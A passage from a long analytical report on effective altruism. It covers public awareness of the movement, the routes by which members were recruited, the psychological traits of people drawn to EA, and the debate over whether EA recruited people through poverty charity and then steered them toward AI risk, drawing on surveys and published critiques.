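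The Centre set a lower growth target for 2026, 10% to 15% at each level, so that it could prepare for much faster growth from 2027. The newsletter began the year with almost 64,000 subscribers. In November Robinson told AFP, "We're on an up right now", and pointed to attendance at the October conference in New York. Full counts for 2026 will not be available until the year is over.

### How many people have heard of it?

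Surveys that simply ask people whether they know of effective altruism greatly overstate how many do. In 2023 the pollster YouGov reported that 22% of Americans were familiar with it. Rethink Priorities' more careful Pulse survey showed people a list of terms, and 12% said they had heard of effective altruism. But 8% said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had invented.

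People who ticked EA and claimed to understand it then had to explain it. The strict standard required a clear reference to a core idea, such as doing as much good as possible through charity or a career, or to a person or scandal associated with the movement. Definitions copied from the internet did not count. About 1% of US adults met this standard, and 1% to 2% met a looser one that accepted vaguer answers. Five percent claimed to know longtermism, fewer than claimed to know the invented term.

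Awareness of EA was higher among people who were rich, highly educated or aged between 25 and 45, and two to three times as high among men as among women. Graduates of a group of elite universities were more likely to know of EA than other graduates. This pattern would appear if the movement had recruited on particular campuses, but also if the idea had reached everyone and only certain people had remembered it.

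One per cent of US adults is still more than two million people, many times the number who use the Centre's programmes worldwide, so awareness of EA evidently spreads much more easily than involvement in it.

The first wave of Pulse, in the summer of 2024, had found about the same level of awareness. Davis, Greig and colleagues (2025), in *Rethink Priorities*, listed the organisation's survey projects for 2026 without mentioning a third wave. Another wave would be useful because publicity in autumn 2026 may have made the old figures obsolete. The US Department of War announced on X that it was focused on "Americanism, not effective altruism". The philosopher Peter Singer (2026), who helped to launch the movement, replied in October with *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*. He noted that *The Economist* had just called EA "this century's biggest idea" on its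 cover. If awareness has jumped, much of the publicity will have come from the movement's opponents.

### Where members first heard of it

The best evidence about routes comes from the EA Survey, in which members report how they found the movement. The 2024 edition had roughly 1,850 respondents (Ballan, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*). The most common answer was a personal contact, at 17.9%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 15.8% and a book, article or blog post at 12.7%. About 8% had first heard of EA from a local or university group.

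Only about a quarter of members discovered effective altruism through someone they knew or a group they could visit. Most of the others found it through a website, blog, book or podcast, which is closer to broadcasting than to spread by personal contact. A single broadcaster can have a large effect. Of 136 people who discovered effective altruism through a podcast, half named Sam Harris's *Making Sense*.

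A growing share of people have also been finding effective altruism through broadcast sources rather than personal contacts. In *EA Survey 2022*, 22.6% had heard of it through a personal contact. The share who heard of it through 80,000 Hours rose from 3–5% in 2014 and 2015 to 24.6% among the newest members in 2024. These categories overlap, since some people heard about 80,000 Hours from a friend, so the survey may understate the role of friends.

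Personal contact seems to matter more once people have heard of EA. The survey asked respondents what had been important in getting them involved, and those who chose at least one factor picked almost four on average. Among highly engaged members, 60.9% chose personal contact with other effective altruists, compared with 26.5% of less engaged members. For EA groups, the figures were 40.5% and 19%. We would expect this pattern if commitment spreads as a complex contagion.

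This pattern could also arise because keen people seek each other out. Highly engaged members were far more likely than less engaged members to name EA Global as important (24.9% versus 3.3%), but EA Global selects its attendees partly for their commitment. The survey can't show whether the commitment or the contact came first.

The survey also misses people who heard about EA but did not stay involved, so it over-represents the routes whose recruits stay. Its results depend too on who shares the questionnaire. Excluding respondents who came to the survey through 80,000 Hours lowers the share who first heard of EA there from 15.8% to 11.5%.

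### Fidelity against reach

If friends and discussion groups produce the most committed members, EA might do better to avoid mass publicity. Many effective altruists have favoured slow, personal growth for a related reason. They want to preserve fidelity, their term for how much of an idea survives when one person passes it to another.

EA's advice depends on qualifications that are easy to lose. The suggestion that a well-paid job might be the best way for some people to do good can quickly turn into "get rich and give it away". A short news report has little room for the qualifications, and its readers can't ask questions. In a long conversation or a weekly discussion group, someone can notice a misunderstanding and correct it. Errors tend to last, because a person who has rejected a caricature of EA may never consider the actual ideas and may pass the caricature on to others. On this view,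 giving a hundred people an accurate account can be worth more than giving ten thousand a poor one. Robinson similarly told AFP that EA's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes".

Sperber's theory that listeners rebuild ideas from what they already know makes the worry about fidelity more plausible, but it applies to conversation too. If a qualification has an 80% chance of being kept in each retelling, the chance that it remains after four retellings is about 41% (0.8⁴). A book, by contrast, gives every reader the author's own words. The fidelity argument is therefore a good reason to prefer long explanations to short ones, but a weaker reason to prefer conversations with friends to mass media.

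The first argument for mass outreach is that few people know about EA. Recruiting only through members' friends also tends to bring in people like the existing members, though not in every respect. In the 2024 survey, about 25% of women and 15% of men had come through a personal contact. 80,000 Hours had introduced 22.4% of non-white members and 13.4% of white ones. And if EA's members stay quiet, other people may still describe its ideas inaccurately. Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, told AFP he was glad that EA had no leader or spokesperson, even though "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

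### Instagram in the Netherlands

EA Netherlands, a national organisation with two staff, tried wider outreach in 2025. In a comment on one of Rethink Priorities' Pulse reports, it said the low awareness figures had made it suspect that too few people were hearing of EA. It hired one agency to run paid social media advertising and another to promote its brand, and it rebuilt its website.

In early 2024, almost none of the applicants to EA Netherlands' introductory course came through Instagram. By mid-2025, between 57% and 73% did. Applications rose from about 93 in all of 2024 to about 100 a quarter, and course completions rose from 36 to 87. EA Netherlands reports marketing costs of about €18,000, or roughly €350 for each additional person who finished, if the marketing brought in all of them. The increase followed the advertising and came mainly through the channel that carried it, which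 makes it the clearest case of broadcast in the movement's records.

The advertisements probably did more to find sympathetic people than to convert indifferent ones. The share of participants who had never engaged with EA material rose from 41% to 64%, but applicants' pre-course scores also rose, from 5.44 to 5.96 for expansive altruism and from 5.11 to 5.68 for focus on effectiveness, though applicants may have guessed which answers the organisers wanted. The organisation calls sympathetic newcomers "proto-EAs waiting to be reached".

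The results were mixed for the fidelity argument. The share of participants who reported a significant increase in their effective giving after the course rose from 53% in 2023 to 75% in January 2026, though these figures are self-reported. But attendance became less reliable in the larger groups. A score based on how willing participants were to recommend the course fell from 62 in 2024 to 46 in 2025 and 38 in January 2026.

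EA Netherlands also tried to create contagion on purpose. Drawing on Centola's work, it ran six events to build "wide bridges", or sets of overlapping ties between two communities, so that newcomers would hear about EA from several people they trusted. It judged that only one had worked, an evening on women's empowerment held with partner organisations that brought their own networks. Of the 26 attendees, 54% were new to EA, compared with 9% at three co-working days on AI safety.

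Personal influence is easier to see among people who have already joined. An employee of a large Dutch technology company helped organise a workplace giving group, and hundreds of colleagues have since donated more than $850,000. EA Netherlands commissioned researchers, who did not know which programme they were evaluating, to interview 24 people who had dealt with the organisation. EA Netherlands concluded that a sense of belonging and meeting in person turned interest into commitment. For 2026, it plans more events and meeting places before another large push for recruits.

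The Dutch results and the EA Survey suggest that broadcasts now introduce most people to EA, while contact with other members helps to keep some of them involved. The evidence for broadcasts is stronger because the organisers know when they started advertising and can see where applicants came from. No one has randomly assigned some newcomers to meet committed members and compared them with newcomers who were not assigned to do so.

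Even when people make a public pledge at a conference, the conference may have influenced them less than it appears. At the organisation's Amsterdam conference in December 2025, 57 people took a Giving What We Can pledge, which the organisers expected to yield about $2.9 million over the donors' lifetimes. They estimated that only $436,000 of this, or about 15%, would not have been given anyway.

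## Why do these ideas appeal to some people and not to others?

The Dutch organisers hoped to reach "proto-EAs", people who find effective altruism appealing as soon as they hear about it. Psychologists have tried to measure what these people have in common. Their work is relevant to ideological fit, which is how well an idea matches a person's existing values, interests or habits of thought.

### Two traits

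Most generous people don't give in the way EA recommends. In *The Psychology of (In)Effective Altruism*, Caviola, Schubert and Greene (2021) note that few donors prioritize effectiveness, even though the most effective charities are hundreds of times more effective than typical ones. Caviola and other researchers later ran ten studies to find what sets proto-EAs apart. They wrote a long list of statements about doing good, dropped those that did not predict interest in EA, and looked for groups of statements that each person tended to answer similarly. The answers pointed to two separate traits.

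Expansive altruism is a willingness to spend one's own time or money on others, however distant they are. People who score highly on it say they would give up a great deal to help people they will never meet. They also tend to agree that suffering matters about equally in all species, and that the well-being of people thousands of years from now deserves a lot of emphasis.

Effectiveness-focus is a willingness to do the most good per dollar or hour even when that is uncomfortable. High scorers agree that people should follow evidence and reason over emotional preferences, and should usually help a larger group over a smaller one even if it seems unfair. The researchers deliberately worded the statements harshly because nearly everyone favours effectiveness in the abstract.

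In a US sample, expansive altruism and effectiveness-focus were only weakly correlated (0.23). Expansive altruism predicted how much money people gave away instead of keeping (0.34), while effectiveness-focus hardly did (0.09). But effectiveness-focus predicted whether people would help multiple anonymous victims over one identifiable victim (0.29), and expansive altruism did not. People may therefore give generously to whichever cause moves them without focusing on effectiveness, or agree that charities should be efficient without donating to them.

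Few people score highly on both. The table shows how many reached each average score, out of 7, on both scales.

| Average score on both scales | US adults (534) | New York University undergraduates (96) | Effective altruists (226) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 49% | 39% | 95% |
| 5 or more | 14% | 6% | 81% |
| 6 or more | 3% | 2% | 33% |

The gap between effective altruists and everyone else is partly an artefact, since the researchers chose statements that predicted interest in EA. Members may also have come to agree with the statements after joining. In the Dutch figures, though, applicants to the introductory course scored highly on both traits before it began. This suggests that joining doesn't explain the whole gap, although some applicants had already read about EA.

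Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026) have since used the scales in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* to compare 119 effective altruists with 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 members of the public. The effective altruists scored highly on both traits. The organ donors scored higher than the public on expansive altruism but lower on effectiveness-focus, so people can be extremely generous to strangers and still dislike EA's way of choosing whom to help. However, when choosing between charities, the donors picked the more effective one more often than the public did.

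### The students who had never heard of it

In 2022 Caviola's group surveyed 938 New York University students, of whom only 7.4% could explain what EA was. All the students then read a one-page introduction to EA, and 25% agreed with it fairly strongly. The researchers classed 8.8% as very sympathetic, meaning they agreed with the basic ideas, wanted to learn more and scored highly on both traits.

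Only 14.5% of these very sympathetic students knew what EA was before the survey. The researchers estimated that the university had about 3,800 students who would like EA but did not know of it.

About one in six of the students who already knew of EA were very sympathetic to it, compared with one in twelve of the others. Learning about EA may have made some of them more sympathetic, or people already inclined to like it may have been more likely to find it. Students who disagreed with the introduction often objected that personal connections should be part of doing good, that the approach lacked empathy, or that treating everyone as equal ignored minority groups. Some found it too idealistic or too Western.

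Far fewer students acted on their sympathy than expressed it. Almost 63% said they could imagine giving away a tenth of their income, a figure the researchers called completely implausible, and 43% could imagine changing career to do the most good. 27% said they would be interested in signing up for a newsletter, but when the survey showed those students a link, only 2.3% of the whole sample clicked on it, and only two people with New York University addresses subscribed during that period. More students, 5.7%, clicked on a link for a free book. Respondents also seem to have agreed with almost anything that sounded kind. 14.7% said they were members of the EA community, twice as many as could explain what it was.

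The 8.8% figure is therefore probably too high an estimate of potential members. If one in twenty of the very sympathetic students would ever change their career or give away a large share of their income, potential members would make up 0.44% of the student body. Nobody knows the real conversion rate, and measuring it would require following sympathetic students for years.

### Why receptive people need to cluster

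A small receptive minority makes it hard for an idea to spread by word of mouth. The earlier example of a reproduction number (R) of 1.6 assumed that each convert had 20 conversations a year with receptive people. Suppose that converts instead talk to students at random and that 8.8% of students are receptive. Fewer than two of the 20 conversations would then be with a receptive person, and:

R = 1.6 × 0.088 ≈ 0.14

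Ten converts would produce one or two more, and the idea would die out. For R to exceed 1, more than 62.5% of the people a convert talks to would have to be receptive (1 ÷ 1.6). No ordinary university comes close, but a rationalist forum or a philosophy discussion group might. Homophily makes contagion hard for researchers to identify, but it may also make contagion possible for an idea with such narrow appeal.

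Broadcasts such as podcasts and advertisements can get around this problem by reaching scattered people who would never meet a convert. With R at 0.14, every 100 people recruited by a broadcast would bring in about 16 others, including those recruited indirectly. Numbers could keep rising, but only while the broadcasts continued. All these figures except the 8.8% are invented, and the receptive share could be quite different outside one expensive American university.

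### Approval of the charitable version

Most US adults who have not heard of EA respond positively when shown a short description of it. Rethink Priorities' Pulse survey of early 2025 estimated that 57% would respond positively, 36% neutrally and 7% negatively. Among Democrats, 67% responded positively, compared with 50% of Republicans. Approval had fallen slightly since the previous summer, most noticeably among Republicans, older people and those with less education.

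People who already knew about EA had stronger opinions. Between 65% and 70% were positive, but 20% to 28% were negative. That negative share was about three or four times as high as among those who had just read the description. Some of this hostility may come from the FTX scandal. It may also be easier to like a few sentences about helping people than a movement with a history and a list of priorities.

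The description is mostly about charity. It describes effective altruists as using evidence to find the best ways of doing good, for example by comparing how much charities achieve per dollar. AI appears only once, at the end, as an example of a risk to the long-term future. A reader could approve of the description because they like efficient charities and still find the idea of human extinction from AI absurd. The 57% therefore does not measure how well AI x-risk fits what Americans already believe.

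The New York University survey asked about the two ideas separately. Students' agreement with EA averaged 4.8 out of 7, while they rated the plausibility of the argument that uncontrolled AI could cause extinction at 3.9. The two ratings were only weakly related (0.15). Students who already knew about EA were no more convinced by it than the rest. In a follow-up, 27 first-year students taking a Stanford course called "Preventing Human Extinction" scored about the same as the general public on the two EA traits. Interest in extinction and attraction to EA seem to have partly different sources. But these surveys predate ChatGPT, and students would probably rate the AI argument differently now.

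Some students took the risk of extinction seriously but did not share EA's view that reducing it should be a priority. After reading an estimate that humanity had a one in six chance of going extinct this century, about half of the students put the chance at 10% or more. Of those, 47.9% did not consider reducing such risks a global priority.

### Who joins

Of the 2,078 respondents in the 2024 EA Survey's demographic analysis, 68.8% were men and 75% were white, and their average age was 32.4. Almost 80% of those who named a university had attended one ranked in the world's top 200. Politically, 70% leaned left and 4.5% right. Forlini (2026) observes in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that this profile makes the movement an easy political target and easy to caricature as elitist.

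Ideological fit explains some of this profile. Left-wing Americans scored higher on both traits, especially expansive altruism (0.33). But left-leaning members of EA outnumber right-leaning members by more than 15 to 1, while Democrats were only about a third more likely than Republicans to approve of the description. A modest difference in average opinion can be larger among the most enthusiastic people, though probably not this large. The movement also recruited at universities, where left-wing students are common, and once most members leaned left, a conservative newcomer may have felt out of place.

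Fit explains even less of the movement's educational profile. Among US adults, more educated people scored slightly lower on expansive altruism. At New York University, students with higher admission test scores were more likely to know about EA but no more likely to agree with it. Black and Hispanic Americans liked the Pulse description more than average but were less likely to know about EA. These results suggest that the movement's composition depends a lot on where it recruited.

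The evidence on gender is contradictory. In the US trait studies, men made up 73% of the 75 people who scored at least 5 on both scales, which is close to their share of the movement. But at New York University, gender did not predict agreement with EA, and women rated the Pulse description more highly than the population as a whole. The harsh wording of the effectiveness statements may put women off more than the idea itself does.

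Diet is a rough test of whether members influence one another. About 46% of survey respondents were vegan or vegetarian, far more than in the general population. If members gradually persuaded one another to give up meat, people who joined earlier should be more likely to have done so, but the survey found no clear pattern by year of joining. This suggests that EA attracted people who already cared about animals, although quick persuasion after joining would produce the same pattern.

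### The technology industry

There is little evidence that EA especially suits people who build software or make money from it, an idea prompted by its popularity in Silicon Valley. At New York University, computer and data science students were more likely to know about EA (0.11), but not more likely to agree with it. They were very slightly more likely to accept the general argument about existential risk (0.07). Among 134 US graduates, degree subject was unrelated to either trait, although those with science and technology degrees were more willing to consider giving away a tenth of their income.

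If a habit of optimising metrics at work drew people to EA, the difference should have appeared in effectiveness-focus, but it did not. The results also don't support Gyauch-Lewis's claim that EA appeals to the rich because it justifies their power, since people with higher incomes scored slightly lower on expansive altruism and about the same on effectiveness-focus. But the participants were online survey workers, who are unlikely to include many technology billionaires, and none of these studies examined people who work in the technology industry.

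A better-supported explanation is that EA attracts people who enjoy difficult thinking, whatever their job. Law and colleagues found that effective altruists reported enjoying mental effort more than the public did and performed better on problems with tempting wrong answers. They were worse at identifying emotions in written statements, but did not differ significantly from the public in concern for others. Evidence on open-mindedness is mixed. Kara-Yakoubian (2024) reports in *People who pledge 10% of their income to charity* that people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge were unusually open-minded. But Law and colleagues found no significant difference between effective altruists and the public in willingness to revise their views.

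Early recruitment through LessWrong could produce a cluster of programmers in EA even if programmers were no more receptive than anyone else. Members' career choices add to the cluster. According to Forlini, many effective altruists went to work at the leading AI companies because they already believed that AI could do great good or great harm. Their presence there therefore doesn't show that the industry made them receptive.

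### Utilitarian ethics

There is evidence that effective altruism (EA) fits utilitarians, who believe the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. *What about deontology*, an essay on the EA Forum, cites a 2017 survey in which more than half of effective altruists leaned towards utilitarianism and another 12% towards other forms of consequentialism, the view that only results make an action right or wrong. Fewer than 4% favoured deontology, which holds that some actions are wrong whatever their results.

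Not all effective altruists apply consequentialism to their whole lives. In *What do staff at CEA believe?*, an informal survey of staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, about a third of respondents called themselves "very consequentialist". Many others said they leaned that way when choosing projects but took a more ordinary approach to daily life. A commenter on *Personality traits associated with being involved in EA* distinguishes a habit of thinking about consequences from explicit belief in a moral theory, which most people don't have.

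Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, used a questionnaire to measure impartial beneficence in effective altruists, organ donors and members of the public. Impartial beneficence is the part of utilitarian thinking that holds that people should help wherever they can do the most good, regardless of personal ties. Both groups of altruists scored above the public, and the effective altruists scored highest. They also reported less moral concern for friends and family than the public did, but more for outsiders, stigmatised people and animals.

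The other part is instrumental harm, the belief that it can be right to harm a few people to benefit many. EA's founding texts reject this view, but effective altruists scored 0.96 standard deviations above the public on this measure. If scores follow a bell curve, the average effective altruist accepts such harm more readily than about five in six members of the public. The organ donors did not share this tendency, so it isn't a general feature of people who make sacrifices for strangers.

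Comparing groups can't show whether people with utilitarian instincts join EA or whether members acquire those instincts from one another. The US trait studies support the first explanation, since few of their participants could have known about EA. Participants with a stronger effectiveness-focus were already more accepting of instrumental harm (0.34) and more willing to approve of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others (0.31).

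Exposure to EA can still change some people's choices. In a randomised experiment with real donations, it increased support for charities with an international focus, mainly among people with less universalist preferences. These people should have been harder to persuade if influence depended on ideological fit. Choosing between charities is a much smaller step than joining a movement, but the result suggests that poor fit does not rule out influence.

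### A substitute for religion?

Critics sometimes compare fear of AI to religious prophecies about the end of the world, but resemblance alone is no evidence about why anyone believes either, since similar stories can attract people for different reasons. Some people who expect superhuman AI do predict either paradise or doom, and a small group believes it has seen the danger before everyone else. EA also has something like a tithe in its 10% pledge.

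If fear of AI fills a gap left by religion, it should appeal most to people who have no religion. Matthew Billet and colleagues surveyed 1,409 US adults, from five religious groups and the nonreligious, about apocalyptic beliefs. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, a summary from the university where Billet did the research, reports that nearly a third expected the world to end in their lifetime. Most people, religious or not, thought humans would play a part in it. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that nonreligious people thought the end was further off than religious people did, and rarely expected any good to come of it. So nonreligious people, as a group, do not seem to have replaced religious prophecy with an equally urgent secular version.

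The survey better supports a weaker claim, that people who expect the world to end are more likely to take warnings about AI seriously. Each participant considered one of five kinds of global risk, including technological risks such as unregulated AI. Those who thought the end was near, or that humans would cause it, saw the risks as more severe. Petrova notes that this pattern remained after the researchers accounted for neuroticism, political conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism. But someone who already fears AI has good reason to say that the end is near and that humans will cause it, so the fear may have come first.

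The New York University survey is slight evidence against the idea that these beliefs substitute for religion. Students who were more religious found the argument about AI extinction a little more plausible (0.15), although the most common answer to the question about religion was "not religious". In the US trait studies, religious people scored slightly lower on effectiveness-focus (−0.16). Religion may therefore make people a little more receptive to warnings about AI but a little less receptive to effective altruism.

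## Did effective altruism recruit people through charity and then turn them to AI risk?

Among New York University students, liking effective altruism was only weakly related to fearing AI. Yet people who have joined the movement now rate AI risk and global poverty about equally as its top cause. Critics attribute the difference to a bait-and-switch, in which the movement attracted people with charitable causes such as malaria nets and then steered them towards AI.

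### The charge

The most detailed case is Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023). She spent four years reading EA's online forums without taking part, and analysed 4,836 documents published by the movement's members and organisations. She argues that EA had two messages from the beginning. In newspapers, talks and popular books, its leaders talked about giving to effective charities for the world's poorest people. On the forums, they and the most committed members were more interested in existential risk, especially from AI, an agenda she traces to the transhumanists of the early 2000s.

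The same phrases could carry both messages. To newspaper readers, "impartiality" meant that a child's life matters equally wherever the child is born. On the forums, it also meant that a life matters equally whenever it is lived, which makes the far future enormously important. Gleiberman calls this a "credibility bridge" because someone who accepts the first meaning is already part of the way to accepting the second. The Centre for Effective Altruism pictured recruitment as a funnel, with a large audience at the top and a small, committed core at the bottom.

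Her evidence about the founders goes back to 2004. By then Toby Ord, who later co-founded Giving What We Can, was working with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Ord was a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied existential risk, when he had the idea for Giving What We Can in 2007. Nick Beckstead helped start its first US chapter in 2010. The following year he won the institute's essay contest with an extract from his doctoral dissertation on existential risk, which he titled *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. He presented himself to journalists in those years as someone trying to end global poverty.

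Some people openly recommended this tactic. In 2011 a high-school student on Felicifia, a forum for utilitarians, said that the group that became 80,000 Hours always seemed to talk about "lives saved". A pseudonymous leader of Giving What We Can replied that this was exactly right for the group's public face, and that it should "let hardcore members hear about x-risk". Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the rest of EA mattered to him only because it drew people into "the actual plot". In 2015 the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander agreed that supporters of AI risk charities should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces".

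In 2016 Open Philanthropy, which distributes Moskovitz's fortune, made AI safety a priority, and 80,000 Hours put AI and other existential risks at the top of its list of the world's most pressing problems. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, Weiss-Blatt argues that this was the original plan, though outsiders saw it as a change of direction. She calls EA a Trojan horse and concludes that its founders set out "from day one" to mislead donors and new members.

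### What the documents support

Gleiberman doesn't go that far. She has no doubt that effective altruists, including those who work on AI, sincerely believe they are doing good. But her documents show that several founders took existential risk seriously from the start, and that some influential people wanted to keep it out of the publicity.

They are weaker evidence that the founders had a plan. Yudkowsky and Alexander were prominent sympathisers giving their opinions, and neither founded Giving What We Can or the Centre for Effective Altruism. The leader on Felicifia estimated that only 10% to 15% of Giving What We Can's general membership was interested in existential risk. Gleiberman also prioritised posts about how to present EA, so she was bound to find a lot of talk about public relations.

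At least one quotation is weaker evidence than it seems. Gleiberman and Weiss-Blatt both report that Habryka of LessWrong saw the public's perception of EA as the only reason to keep funding anything besides longtermist work. But he wrote that his "primary reason" was to avoid breaking "implicit promises" the movement had made to outsiders, which may reflect more than a concern for appearances.

Defenders can point out that all this material was public. Gleiberman describes the agenda as "hidden in plain sight", and she relied on documents anyone could open. After 2016, a student who looked up 80,000 Hours' priorities would have found AI at the top. This defence is good for recent recruits but poor for those who joined between about 2013 and 2016, when the movement sought a wide audience through books and newspaper columns. Few people who read a column about malaria nets would have gone looking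 for a doctoral dissertation or an old forum thread.

Another defence is that EA is supposed to change people's minds, so someone who starts with poverty and ends with AI may simply have applied its method. One member quoted by Gleiberman took several years to accept the case for existential risk but "never felt duped". Others did feel duped. Sam Hilton, who had organised EA groups, suspected that his careers adviser at 80,000 Hours had a hidden agenda to push him towards AI. This defence doesn't excuse an adviser who has already settled on the answer but presents the question as open.

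The philosopher Jeff Sebo (2024) suggests that effective altruism is "partly esoteric", because doing the most good requires people to pursue nearer goals chosen to serve that aim. This indirectness need not be deceptive. A charity can focus on malaria nets because it believes they are the best way to help, and tell its donors so. It deceives donors if it promotes nets mainly to find recruits for something else and hides this from them.

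The best evidence that effective altruism's work on poverty was more than a recruiting tool is that, as Robinson noted, global health has long received more money than AI safety. According to a commenter on a March 2026 essay by Matt Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) increased its funding for GiveWell in 2026 from $100 million to $275 million. Some effective altruists have defended such giving as good for the movement's reputation, but hundreds of millions of dollars would be a very large amount to spend for that reason alone. Donations made to buy bed nets also did buy them. The charge of bait and switch is more serious for people who gave their careers, because they could not earmark their careers for a cause the way donors could earmark money.

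### Concealment or a change of mind?

Whether a leader hid a view or came to it gradually depends on what they believed at the time, which is hard to establish in MacAskill's case. In 2022 he wrote that it had taken him "a long time to come around to longtermism". But in November 2012 he had written on LessWrong that, if you take the arguments about existential risk seriously, reducing it dwarfs the alleviation of poverty. In 2015 he published *Doing Good Better*, the movement's most popular introduction, which concentrated on poverty. This could suggest that he held back his real view, but his 2012 claim was conditional, and he may still have been making up his mind.

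Private letters, strategy papers and donation records from those years would help. If a leader gave their own money to AI research while urging the public to buy bed nets, that would suggest concealment. A change of mind would be more likely if their giving and their public advice changed at about the same time. Brennan complained in 2017 that people who donated only to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's AI safety organisation, were writing introductions to EA full of poverty examples. This complaint is the right kind of evidence, but it is one insider's claim about unnamed people.

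Instructions to recruiters are also evidence. A 2019 guide for EA organisers acknowledged that poverty and animal welfare were easier to talk about, but advised mentioning a wide range of causes so that newcomers would not feel misled. The organisers may have wanted to be honest or to avoid looking dishonest, but in either case they were no longer following the advice given on Felicifia.

### Did members change their minds?

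If the funnel works as Gleiberman describes, people should arrive caring about poverty and move towards AI as they become more involved. But the share of members who prioritise AI could also grow without anyone changing their mind, if new members arrive already worried about it or members who prefer other causes leave. Suppose that 60 of 100 members prioritise reducing poverty and 40 prioritise AI. If half of the first group and a quarter of the second leave, 30 of each remain, and AI's share rises from 40% to 50%.

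The best way to detect conversion is to follow the same people over time. Hurford and Barnett (2017) matched 184 people who had answered the EA Survey in both 2015 and 2017. Of these, 36 raised AI to a top or near-top priority and seven lowered it, while nine raised poverty and 17 lowered it. So individuals did move towards AI, but most of them did not give up on poverty, since they could rate several causes highly.

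These figures don't show that EA caused the shift. AI was advancing during those years, and EA's main funder and careers organisation had both just made it a priority. The sample also leaves out anyone who had quit by 2017.

Comparisons between new and long-standing members are less consistent. In 2017, people who had joined by 2013 were much less likely than later arrivals to give poverty a high priority, as the funnel would predict. But in 2015, newcomers were less keen on poverty as a cause than existing members were. Hurford and Barnett concluded that the people who had joined by 2013 might have been less interested in poverty from the start, which is plausible given how many early members came from LessWrong.

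Hurford and Barnett's results from this survey only partly supported the claim that new members typically start with poverty and later branch out to causes such as AI. They introduced the claim as "a commonly held narrative" they were about to test, but Gleiberman and Weiss-Blatt both cite the survey as confirming it.

In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, 42% of the 1,944 members who answered the question said their main cause had changed since they joined. Among those who had switched, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% had moved towards the long-term future, a category that includes AI. Fewer than a quarter of respondents can therefore have moved from global poverty to the long-term future. Of the members who put the long-term future first, 55% had changed cause since joining, and the other 45% apparently favoured it already when they joined. These answers rely on members'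 memories.

Spending longer in the movement seems to make little difference. Members who had switched had been involved for an average of 3.6 years, compared with 3.2 for those who had not. Depth of involvement matters more. In the 2020 survey, highly engaged members favoured longtermist causes more than less engaged members who had joined in the same year.

Some of this is probably social influence. Austin Chen, who co-founded the forecasting company Manifold Markets, wrote in 2020 that "basically all the smart EA people I trust" seemed to be longtermists, and that he felt "a vague obligation to join in too". He also found the position well argued, so even from his own account it is hard to tell how much the arguments persuaded him and how much the people did. Rethink Priorities found that members who had received coaching from 80,000 Hours were 15 percentage points more likely to put the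 long-term future first, after adjusting for other characteristics. The coaching may have persuaded them, but people already interested in AI also had more reason to ask for it.

Some people who disagreed about causes seem to have left. In both 2019 and 2020, differences over causes were among the reasons members gave most often for losing interest in EA. In 2024, members who gave AI a higher priority were more satisfied with the community, while satisfaction fell among those who put global poverty highest. Yet members' expectations of still being involved in three years varied little with the causes they favoured. The surveys mostly reach people who stayed, so nobody can say how much departures have changed the averages. Rethink Priorities called its information on why people don't engage with EA "limited and skewed", and asked members to refer acquaintances who had lost interest or never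 joined in.

Ballan reports that AI risk and animal welfare are the only causes whose ratings have risen steadily since the surveys first included them. The rise of animal welfare doesn't fit the idea of a funnel that leads only to AI, and neither does the way highly engaged members would divide the movement's resources. In 2024 they would have given 39% to longtermist causes and 30% to helping people in the near term, while less engaged members would have given 30% and 46%. Gleiberman is right that the core differs from the periphery, but the core still supports helping the poor.

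Even this result is compatible with her thesis, because she describes people who see EA as a way to reduce poverty as "grassroots effective altruists" and distinguishes them from the founders, funders and committed members who decide what the movement really is. She has a point about power, since a survey counts a student and a major funder equally. In 2019, leaders of EA organisations wanted a larger share of resources to go to AI and other existential risks than members did in 2023. But if she excludes people from the core for prioritising poverty reduction, the core will favour AI by definition.

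### Dropping the label

More recently, people who came to AI through EA have been dropping the EA label and calling themselves AI safety workers. Reardon gives three reasons. The FTX scandal made many of them ashamed to be associated with EA. The field was becoming more professional, and employers who needed accountants and policy experts did not want to put them off with pledges, veganism or unusual philosophy. And as leading effective altruists came to agree that AI mattered most, recruits no longer needed to work through the arguments about poverty and animals to reach the same conclusion, because an organisation could just tell them that AI might be dangerous and offer them a job.

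Recruiters who take this approach are more open than earlier ones about what the work involves, but they can be less open about where the idea came from. Reardon worries that people who join this way never learn to question the conclusion. He has a stake in the old approach because he is trying to revive in-person EA communities. He predicts that effective altruists will proudly use the label again within a few years. No one has counted how many people have dropped it.

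Members who work on other causes can feel left behind by the change. One commenter on Reardon's essay still wanted to do as much good as possible but got less and less from EA conferences, where most conversations were about AI. The commenter pointed to Forethought, a research organisation that once supported doctoral students working on a wide range of global priorities and now concentrates on the transition to superintelligent AI. 80,000 Hours has also narrowed its focus to AI, and because it introduces so many new members to EA, more recruits are likely to arrive already interested in AI.

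The change of label will also make the surveys harder to interpret. AI safety workers who no longer think of themselves as effective altruists have little reason to fill in the EA Survey. If enough of them stop answering it, AI risk's rating among members could fall even as more people work on it.

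## How did AI risk ideas reach AI companies, governments and newsrooms?

For most of the past decade, people worried about existential risk from AI made little effort to reach the general public. Wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and grants aimed at elite institutions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. People who went through these programmes found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. A handful of people in influential positions can change what a company or a ministry does, even if hardly any voters could explain effective altruism.

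### An epistemic community

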